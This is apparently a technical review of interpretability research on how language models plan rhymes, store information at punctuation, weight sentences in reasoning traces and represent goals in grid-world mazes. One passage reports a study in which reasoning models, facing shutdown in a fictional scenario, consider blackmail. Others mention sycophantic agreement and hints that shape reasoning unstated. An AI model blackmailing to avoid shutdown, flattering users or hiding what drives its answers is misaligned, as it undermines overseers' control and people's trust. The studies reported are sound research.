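The blocking result could have a simple explanation: some heads read both positions, so blocking one shifts their attention weight to the other. It is unknown whether Gemma-3-27B has such heads. Ma and Rui found five heads that write the rhyme to the newline, but they did not look for the heads that read it from there.

The newline seems to encode a rhyme sound more than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues steered towards one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light", they could change that word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Steering between rhyme sounds worked much better. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models, which would be consistent with the "rabbit" features in Haiku.

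### Four definitions of planning

Ma and Rui count a position as a planning site if putting a new state there redirects the ending, while other researchers require more evidence. By Ma and Rui's standard, the rhyme word in the prompt is a planning site in most of the models, even in the lowest layers, where its state contains little beyond the word itself.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. Their example is a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A representation of Austin at "Texas" may well cause the later "Austin", but the model would write "is" anyway, so only the forward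 planning condition holds.

Maar and colleagues draw the same distinction, but they only require the representation to encode some property of the goal, such as a rhyme sound. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives the narrowest definition. A feature must point to one specific future token, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the output.

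| Study | What the state must encode | What changing it must affect | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | the coming rhyme | the ending | newline is a planning site only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | some property of the goal word | the ending, and earlier words that make it likelier | planning in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | a specific word or concept | the ending, and earlier words that prepare for it | forward planning in larger Qwen-3 models, little backward planning |
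| Nainani and colleagues | one specific token | the next token, one in between, and the final token | no planning in Gemma-2-2B |

The evidence for the last row comes largely from a single poem. Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

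The same small model did meet their definition of planning on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active several tokens before the model would write the "1", when it was about to write a comma. When this feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the sorting rule. So whether a model plans can depend on the task as much as on the model.

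### Does the rhyme shape the rest of the line?

Studies of Qwen-3 appear to give opposite answers to this question. Maar and colleagues took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the final word, and had the model regenerate the ending. Without the first line, only the remaining words could favour a rhyme for "brick". In all 23 models, including Qwen-3, the new ending had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The rate was similar for lines written while the model was steered towards a different sound.

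Hanna and Ameisen studied features for vowel and consonant sounds in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the original rhyme's features and amplified those of another rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a fair result given that the 14B model normally rhymes only 60% of the time.

They then kept steering towards the new rhyme and had the model complete two versions of the second line, one written with steering and one without. If the steered version prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing it, but it did so equally often with both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line without making the new rhyme easier to reach.

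Differences between the tests could explain this. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, which may have influenced the rhyme so strongly that it hid any help from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, but they compared the result with chance, and even weak preparation can produce a result above chance.

Their regeneration test also doesn't show when the preparation began. If a model first uses the rhyme two words before the end and writes "in the", "night" becomes a likely ending even without a plan for the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found features of this kind in a minority of couplets, mostly in the larger models. In Gemma 2 9B too, the two reading heads mainly affect the output towards the end of the line.

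The mechanism they traced in Qwen-3 fits this late use. At the start of the second line, the model shows little sign of the rhyme. Near the end, features that detect the end of a line of verse direct attention back to the end of the first line, and attention heads copy the rhyme sound from there. When the researchers suppressed these features, larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets where they had previously succeeded. This agrees with Ma and Rui's patching results, since a model that retrieves the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second does not need a copy at the newline.

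Qwen-3 does meet both conditions over very short distances. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer, "accountant", requires "an". Features for the profession were active before the article, and suppressing them lowered the probability of "an". The 14B model chose "an" correctly over 80% of the time, while models with under 2 billion parameters always wrote "a".

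A change to the article could itself change the answer, with no plan involved. Maar and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma 3 27B how many keys remain when 4 of 7 are lost, and starting its answer with "Now there". Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of cases and answer "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed a representation of the answer as well as the verb. This was their clearest example, and steering changed the number much less often across all the questions.

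Hanna and Ameisen also show that a probe alone can mislead about plans. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that treats the classes equally) of about 0.6 or more in the best models. But when they replaced the state at that token, in all layers, with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

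The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. They also suggest that ordinary training gives little incentive to plan, because the model always sees the correct preceding words, even where its own choice would have been wrong. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might add one, since the model must continue from its own mistakes. They did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat weak planning in small Qwen models as a limit on larger ones.

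### Punctuation as a store of information

The newline in Gemma-3-27B resembles the commas that Tigges and colleagues found to store a character's preferences in Pythia-2.8b. However, the evidence is against a general rule that models store summaries at punctuation marks, so a researcher cannot rely on punctuation to know where to look.

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models were GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for code, and Gemma 2 2B. In each layer, the researchers set only the states of the full stops and question marks to zero to test whether the model needs them, and separately set all other states to zero to test whether the punctuation states are enough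 on their own.

In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, this held only in the first layer. It held in none of Gemma's layers, although punctuation was sufficient in three of them.

Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark that ends the prompt. That token alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. If the model produces its answer from that position, as the prompt format suggests, information has to arrive there by the late layers regardless of where it was stored. The question mark's importance is therefore weak evidence about storage.

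The results for full stops are better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with one from a prompt that stated a different fact, then asked about that fact. In GPT-2, the share of answers that followed the replacement peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. At the same depth, replacing the words of the sentence became much less effective, so the information had probably moved from the words to the full stop. Gemma's answers hardly changed at any layer.

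Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's short context window, or Gemma's training on the outputs of a larger model, might explain the difference. Comparing three models can't establish whether either explanation is right, because the models also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning method. Setting most of a layer's states to zero is also a severe disturbance that doesn't occur in training.

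Storage at punctuation varies within the Gemma family too. Gemma 2 2B showed little sign of it on the reasoning task, while Gemma 2 9B uses the newline for rhyme. The position is specific even in Gemma-3-27B, where patching the comma just before the newline had almost no effect on the ending. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" and to the newline after a first line that ends in such a word. The feature stays inactive at the newline after the second line, where no rhyme is needed.

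## Which earlier sentences a reasoning model attends to

A plan for a rhyme exists only in a model's activations until the rhyme appears. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can also write down a plan and attend to it later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) looks for the sentences in this written reasoning that most affect what follows, and calls them thought anchors.

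The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer open reasoning model from DeepSeek, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. The most common were calculation (33%), recalled facts (20%), planning (16%) and doubt (14%). Doubt includes backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

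### Resampling a sentence

Earlier studies often stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. By that measure, calculations matter most, because the forced answer changes when a result appears. The method misses sentences that set up a calculation whose result comes later.

In one trace, the model has to find how many bits the hexadecimal number 66666 has in binary. It first answers 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits (110). In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and in sentence 41 it arrives at 19. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 doesn't show that sentence's role, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

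Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue. For each sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations that keep it and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence *T* in its place. They kept only the replacements that differ clearly in meaning from *S*, and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *A* is the answer with the original sentence and *A′* the answer with a replacement. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If 80% of continuations give the answer 19 with the original sentence and 40% with a replacement, and the rest give 20, the importance is 0.38.

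Sentences expressing plans or doubt scored higher than those containing calculations or recalled facts, both in this model and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Sentence 13 had the highest score in its trace.

This measure is noisy when few replacements differ in meaning, and it can miss an idea's effect because the model can bring a removed idea back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with the second problem by resampling repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which an AI agent facing shutdown finds emails it could use for blackmail. With a single round of resampling, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When the idea stayed out, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation, which sound most like goals, were the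 easiest to remove and hardly affected the decision.

Some traces have no single critical sentence. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found at least one sentence of high importance in 87% of traces where the model wrongly agreed with the user, but in only 13% of correct traces.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute, since an average trace in the *Thought Anchors* set needs about 14,400 continuations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small probes on a model's activations can predict which sentences are important. Using these probes instead would avoid most of that compute.

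### Receiver heads

Attention weights are much cheaper to examine. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which gives a table of attention between sentences. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it gets from sentences at least four places later. A head that concentrates on a few sentences has a few high scores and many low ones, and kurtosis measures this:

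$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2\right)^2}$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the score of sentence *i* and *v̄* is the mean score.

Suppose a trace has 14 sentences, so that the first ten have at least one sentence four or more places later. Sentence 8 gets average weights of 0.009, 0.011 and 0.013 from sentences 12, 13 and 14, so its score is the mean of these, 0.011. If the other nine sentences each score 0.001, the mean score is 0.002. In thousandths, nine of the deviations from that mean are −1 and the other is 9. Their average fourth power is 657 and their average square is 9, so the kurtosis is 657/9², or about 8.1. A head with scores of 0.001 for five sentences and 0.003 for the other five has the same mean but a kurtosis of 1.

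Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest average kurtosis receiver heads, using the top 16, 32 or 64 depending on the analysis. This definition depends only on how concentrated a head's attention is, whereas retrieval heads are defined by fetching needed content.

Each head's kurtosis is fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between heads' values on one half of the problems and the other. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. Randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, though, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

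These heads attended most to sentences involving planning, doubt or self-checking, and little to sentences involving calculation. The pattern was the same in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and also found that many of the sentences receiving the most attention involved planning or reflection.

In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, receiver heads are more common in later layers. This doesn't seem to be a general rule, since the Llama model shows no such trend. A small informal comparison, *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), found them in late layers of Qwen3-4B-Thinking and early layers of Gemma-3-4B-IT. The evidence that reasoning training sharpens these heads is also mixed. The most attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from the top heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as in its base model, but there was no difference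 between the Llama model and its base.

A sentence's position also affects its score. Later sentences share attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues corrected for these effects only by leaving out the nearest pairs of sentences.

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) connect receiver heads with heads that attend far back. They ranked the heads in Qwen3-4B-Base by the average distance they look back and called the top 30% global. The tokens that attracted the most attention through global heads matched those from receiver heads 61% of the time, against 22% by chance. In 87% of trials, forcing a different token at such a position changed the rest of the reasoning more than doing so elsewhere. But their standard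 setting counts attention only from tokens 10 to 100 places later. That distance fits inside even the 128-token window of gpt-oss, so the result is little evidence about attention over thousands of tokens.

### Removing receiver heads

To test whether reasoning depends on receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues disabled those with the highest kurtosis in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and had the model attempt 32 mathematics problems 16 times each. For comparison, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers.

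| Heads disabled, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256 disabled, the gap between the two kinds was small compared with the uncertainty. With 512 disabled, the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the model had lost over a quarter of its heads, and disabling ordinary heads also cut accuracy by more than 40%.

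Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than the average head, but no small set of them is critical. Exact copying, by contrast, fails in some models after they lose 5% to 9% of their heads. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives the model many chances to correct its errors, which could hide part of the damage.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence had an effect, since attention weights alone don't prove that it did. They blocked all attention to the sentence from every later token, in every layer and head, but left the text unchanged. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed and averaged the logarithm of that change over each later sentence.

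In the hexadecimal trace, the model doubts its answer of 20 in sentence 12. Blocking that sentence strongly affected sentence 43, where the model gives 19. Sentence 43 in turn affected sentence 65, where the model asks why the two answers differ. Sentence 12 also had an effect 54 sentences later, on sentence 66, where the model suggests that leading zeros don't count.

Bogdan and colleagues describe these effects as direct, because the text in between can't change. But blocking every later token from attending to a sentence cuts off both direct reads of that sentence and information relayed through the tokens in between, so a strong effect could come from either.

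In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested the blocking measure on four reasoning models and five datasets. For each method, they deleted the earlier sentences it ranked highest and measured how much less probable a later sentence became. Blocking did better than asking a language model to rank the sentences, but in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset it did worse than their own method, which deletes each sentence in turn and fits a linear model to the effects. The test favours their method somewhat, because both the test and the method delete sentences. On the dataset where they compared blocking with and without the logarithm, it worked better without it for all four models.

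Their method also shows models returning to the question. The prompt's influence, relative to that of earlier reasoning, started high, fell, and typically peaked again 50% to 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that models reach an answer around then and check it against the question.

### How far the measures agree

Sentences with high receiver-head scores tended to have more effect on distant later sentences, as measured by resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces. The effects measured by blocking and by resampling correlated at 0.20 across pairs of sentences, and at 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart.

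These correlations are consistent but weak. A value of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other, and 0.34 for about 12%. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because resampling is noisy and includes effects that pass through rewritten text, while blocking holds the text fixed. But both methods may also give higher values to neighbouring sentences, which would produce some correlation by itself. Comparing only pairs the same distance apart would rule this out.

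The agreement supports claims about types of sentence, averaged over many traces, but it is too weak to identify from attention alone which sentence changed a particular answer. For example, receiver heads favour self-checking sentences, but resampling those sentences has little effect on the answer.

### When the answer stops changing

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also used forced answers to find out when a model settles on its final answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B on mathematics, logic and science questions that the models could not answer correctly without reasoning. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In Gemma, this often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and in gpt-oss after 43% to 68%. The models often questioned or rechecked the answer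 in later sentences but hardly ever changed it.

This fits the low importance of self-checking under resampling. The later text rarely changes the answer in a normal run, but the model does read it, and errors there can overturn an answer that seemed settled. Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss's traces on hard mathematics problems, then forced the model to answer again. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of the answers. Altering half of the numbers before the boundary, with the later text removed, changed 73%. Scalena and colleagues caution against calling the later text useless.

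The boundary also marks when the answer becomes available, which can be well after the model has chosen its approach. In the hexadecimal trace, the boundary would probably fall near sentence 41, where 19 first appears, but resampling puts the turning point at sentence 13, which contains the plan.

### Reading a written plan again

Once a model has written "convert to decimal first", a full-attention head can attend to that sentence at any later step that depends on it. The model doesn't have to carry the plan in its state at every position in between. A probe on the current position could therefore fail to detect a plan that the model is still following and will read again a few tokens later.

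Attention patterns suggest that reasoning models reread their plans. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three small reasoning models as they wrote their solutions after reasoning. Attention moved forward through the reasoning as the solution progressed, and kept returning to plans, constraints and conclusions. Human judges saw this pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and in 3 of 26 incorrect ones. The link between the pattern and correctness is a correlation, and a clear solution that repeats its reasoning in order would show much of the same pattern.

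Written reasoning can also carry information that it never states. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the first part of each trace. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. With the hint removed, it could have influenced the answer only through the sentences the model wrote while the hint was still in the prompt.

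None of this proves that a model reads its plan directly at each step. It might instead carry the plan forward through intermediate states or restate it in later text. To test this, an experimenter could block attention to the plan only from the step the model is writing, leaving all earlier states intact. If the step still followed the plan, the model must have had the information from somewhere else, but if it didn't, that would suggest the model reads the plan directly.

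A later step may draw on earlier information stored in the plan's cache entries as well as on the plan's words. Recomputing those entries without the text before the plan would show how much of the plan's effect comes from its words.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has full attention in every layer, and its sentences average 29 tokens. At that length, a window of 1,024 tokens covers about 35 sentences and a window of 128 covers about four. If gpt-oss has receiver heads, which by definition attend to text at least four sentences back, nearly all of them should be in its full-attention layers.

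## Where an agent in a grid world represents its goal and its next moves

In a maze, researchers know where the agent, the goal and the walls are and can calculate the shortest route, so they can check the model's internal state against what it should contain at each step. They have no such reference for a mathematics trace. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used mazes to look for a map and a plan inside gpt-oss-20b.

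### The task

The model gets a square grid as text, with one token per cell and symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and its own position. It reasons, then answers with one move (up, down, left or right). It gets a new prompt with the updated grid before the next move. The grids measure 7×7 to 15×15 cells and range from open rooms to mazes with a single route between any two points.

The agent's moves followed a shortest route 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

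Arghal and colleagues also tested whether something that only looks like a goal attracts the agent. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They suspect the model learned from games to associate keys with progress. But the prompt for these grids includes the rule that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door, so the attraction may come partly from the instructions.

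### Reading a map from three tokens

The researchers read the residual stream at three tokens from the model's chat template: a marker that ends a message, a marker that starts the next one, and the word "assistant". These tokens appear once before the model reasons and again between its reasoning and its answer. They have nothing to do with mazes, so any information about the grid at these positions must have come through attention.

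Arghal and colleagues decoded a map by giving a probe the activation and the coordinates *x* and *y* of one cell. The probe classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding (for positions outside the smaller grids). Repeating this for every cell produces a complete map. They trained a linear probe and a nonlinear one, which was a small network with 1,024 hidden units.

At layer 15, before reasoning, the nonlinear probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, with a peak of 75.7% on 11×11 grids. Arghal and colleagues report 39.1% for the linear probe at that size, but the chart on their conference poster shows 74.7% and 31.6% for 11×11 grids, and 39.1% for the linear probe on 15×15 grids. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

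The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the linear probe could not have reproduced the map whatever the activations encoded. For a given activation, the probe's score for each label changes by a fixed amount with every step in *x* or *y*, so the cells that get any one label always form a single block without holes. The outer wall of a grid is a ring, so the probe cannot label it correctly. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell.

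Overall accuracy is also weak evidence about what the activations encode. The poster's figures imply that about 56 of the 121 cells in an average 11×11 grid are walls, and 40 of those are the outer wall, which is always in the same place. A rule that labeled every outer cell a wall and every inner cell open, without using the activations, would get about 85% of cells right, more than the probe did.

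The agent and the goal are a better test because their positions vary. The probe's best guess was the agent's exact cell in 83% of 7×7 grids and 40% of 15×15 grids, and the goal's exact cell in 80% and 20%. Random guessing on a 15×15 grid would be right less than 1% of the time. Even on the largest grids, the best guess was on average less than two steps from the correct cell, so the three tokens contain approximate information about where the agent and the goal are.

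The decoded maps look blurred, with several neighbouring cells labelled as the agent. Part of this blur probably comes from how Arghal and colleagues trained the probe. They repeated examples of the rarer cell types until all types were equally common, which encourages a probe to use the rare labels too often.

On 11×11 grids, information about the goal was already available at layer 7. The agent and goal were easiest to locate at layer 15, and accuracy had fallen by layer 23.

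### What changes after reasoning

After the model had reasoned, the same three template tokens contained less of the map and more about the next move.

| Decoded from the activations | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All cells classified correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Agent's cell labelled "agent" | 85% | 55% |
| Goal's cell labelled "goal" | 83% | 56% |
| Open cells labelled "open" | 81% | 51% |
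| Walls labelled "wall" | 68% | 68% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Average error in distance to the goal | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

The probe labelled about four cells per grid as the agent before reasoning and about 11 afterwards, so the map became much vaguer. Walls remained readable, probably because the probe can locate the outer wall from the coordinates alone. Distance to the goal also remained readable, so not all spatial information declined.

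Arghal and colleagues describe this as a shift from a broad picture of the environment towards choosing an action. The numbers are consistent with that, but the model as a whole may not have lost the map, because it can still attend to the grid's own tokens. Once it has chosen a move, it has little need for a copy of the map at the latest token position.

### Decoding a sequence of moves

To look for plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the three activations. The decoder compresses each activation from 2,880 numbers to 1,024, then reads from the three compressed vectors using ten learned queries, one for each future move. It predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't predict the third by continuing a pattern from its first two predictions.

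They scored the decoder by how often its first *N* moves were all correct:

$$\text{prefix accuracy}(N) = \Pr\big[\hat a_1 = a_1, \ldots, \hat a_N = a_N\big]$$

Random guessing gets a sequence of *N* moves right with probability 0.25<sup>*N*</sup>, or 25% for one move and 0.1% for five. The best decoder, which had two layers, did better after reasoning for sequences of up to four moves. From five moves on, it did better before reasoning, with accuracies of 7.3% at five, 5.0% at six and 3.8% at seven. The test set had 300 runs, so 7.3% is at most about 22 of them, and the advantage before reasoning on longer sequences is based on few cases.

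Random guessing is also too weak a baseline. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a decoder that recovered only the first move and repeated it would easily beat 0.1%. The grid also determines the shortest route, so a decoder could compute a route from the positions of the agent and the goal even if the model had not.

Arghal and colleagues compared decoders of different sizes to try to rule out that the decoder was solving the maze. If it were, they argue, a larger decoder should do better, but the four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the two-layer one. With only 3,000 training runs, however, the larger decoder may have overfitted.

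The word "plan" also calls for care here because the agent chooses its second move from a new prompt that contains only the updated grid. The activations from the first decision can affect the second only through the agent's new position. A decoded five-move sequence is therefore a forecast of later decisions, not a stored plan that the model carries out.

### Whether the moves fit the decoded map

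An agent with a faulty map can make a bad move that would have been good if the map were right. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

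Usually one or two of the four moves are optimal, so a fair share of the 57.9% could be chance. The agent's moves also matched the real grid better than the decoded map at every grid size (97.3% versus 90.1% on the smallest grids, and 78.7% versus 78.5% on the largest). The model must therefore have used information that the probe missed.

When a move counted as optimal if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and goal, the match was higher than for the real grid. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, so the match would rise even if the extra positions were meaningless.

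### All three probed layers use full attention

Only the 7×7 and 9×9 grids fit completely inside gpt-oss's 128-token window. The 121 cells of an 11×11 grid would fit on their own, but the prompt also numbers the rows and columns, which adds 22 tokens and takes the grid past the limit. A 13×13 grid has 169 cells, which is too many even without the numbers.

Map accuracy doesn't drop at this boundary, and it peaks at 11×11. This is unsurprising because the researchers chose layers 7, 15 and 23, which all use full attention. In the configuration that OpenAI published for gpt-oss-20b, the 24 layers alternate between local and full attention, starting with a local layer at number 0, so every odd-numbered layer uses full attention. By the end of layer 7, the state at a template token has passed through four full-attention layers, any of which could have attended to the whole grid.

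Arghal and colleagues very probably count layers from zero, since that puts the three they probed a third of the way up, two thirds of the way up and at the top. All three would then use full attention, whereas counting from one would make them all local. Either way, they probed only one type of layer, so their results can't show whether local and full layers represent the goal differently.

Probing layers 0 and 1 would give a cleaner comparison. At layer 0, a template token's state can depend only on the latest 128 tokens, which cover about the bottom half of a 15×15 grid. If a probe could locate a goal in the top half at layer 1 but not at layer 0, full attention in layer 1 must have supplied that information.

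### Replacing the states

To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids in which either the agent or the goal had moved. They kept only pairs where the model chose an optimal move on both grids and no move was optimal on both. They replaced activations from one run with those from the other at four places: all the grid's tokens, only the cells that differed, the template tokens before reasoning, and the template tokens after reasoning.

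Replacing a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the move in 456 runs, but replacing all layers at once did. The paper's main text says this worked only for the grid's tokens and the token just before the action, while its appendix reports that replacing all layers always worked. The move stayed the same, as it should have, in 144 control runs.

We learn little from the successful replacements about where the model computes its move. When every layer's state at the grid's tokens is replaced with the state from another grid, later positions read the same keys and values as if the prompt had contained that other grid. And replacing every layer's state at the token just before the action includes replacing the state that produces the output.

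Some of the failures at layer 23 were also inevitable if the researchers replaced that layer's output, as is usual. It is the last layer, so a change at a template token could not reach the later position where the model names its move. The failures at layers 7 and 15 are more informative because the change could have spread from there. But the original information was still available in other layers and, when template tokens were changed, also at the grid itself.

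Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many layers. Their results are also consistent with the template tokens holding a copy of the map that the model hardly uses. They did not find a planning site like the newline where Gemma-3-27B plans rhymes.

### The belief–action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later measured how well the agent's moves fit the decoded state and how this changes with reasoning. The study used the same model and probed the same three layers, on a single 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. It recorded 3,194 decisions in 200 runs. For comparison, the researchers also forced the model to choose a move at each step without reasoning.

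Their probes predict the agent's location, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The resulting probabilities over possible states are what they call the model's belief, *q*. They also estimated a value *g* for each state by finding values that best explain the moves the agent actually made. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the agent makes move *a* in state *s*, the belief–action gap is

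$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

The gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not making the best move under its decoded belief. Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 40% chance that it is in cell B. Moving up leads to a state worth 4 from A and 1 from B, and moving right leads to one worth 2 from A and 3 from B. Up has an expected value of 2.8 and right has 2.4, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.4. If the agent knew its cell, it could move up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 3.6. The difference of 0.8 between this and the 2.8 for moving up is the value of perfect information. Adding the gap of 0.4 gives a total regret of 1.2.

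| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Over the same interval, the share of test states in which the probe found the agent's exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its belief without making the belief more precise.

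The drop in decoding agrees with the earlier study, but the drop in the gap is harder to interpret. When a belief is spread over more cells, the expected values of the four moves tend to get closer together. That alone shrinks the gap and raises the value of perfect information. Total regret is less sensitive to this shift, and it hardly changed on states the probes had not seen in training, falling from 0.700 to 0.670.

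The estimated values are also unreliable. They correctly predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the gaps of 0.467 in one and 0.268 in the other may not be on the same scale.

### When the model settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues stopped the agent's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose. The forced choice changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. That median is within the range that Scalena and colleagues found for gpt-oss on other problems.

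The model read or reconstructed the grid in 68% of sentences before this point and 29% afterwards. This supports the idea that the final tokens contain less of the map because the model no longer needs it there.

Changes in the model's preferred move rarely came from a corrected view of its surroundings. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of these answers changed in only 14 of those cases. In three failures the researchers examined closely, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but still chose it. Because the runs were separate, the questions may have elicited information that the model did not use when choosing a move.

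### Editing the text and editing the activations

The written reasoning strongly affected the move. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from a second, the model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the second decision, and only 13% to 17% to the move that suited the prompt.

Adding one sentence often switched the model's forced choice. The sentence told the model to double-check and that the correct move was the one it currently ranked second. It switched the choice every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

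Activation edits had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole state at those tokens with one from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

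These edits changed only 12 positions, in traces with a median length of 1,480 tokens, and left the rest of the reasoning in place. The model could still read its earlier conclusions from the remaining text, so the weak effect doesn't prove that the states at those positions are unimportant.

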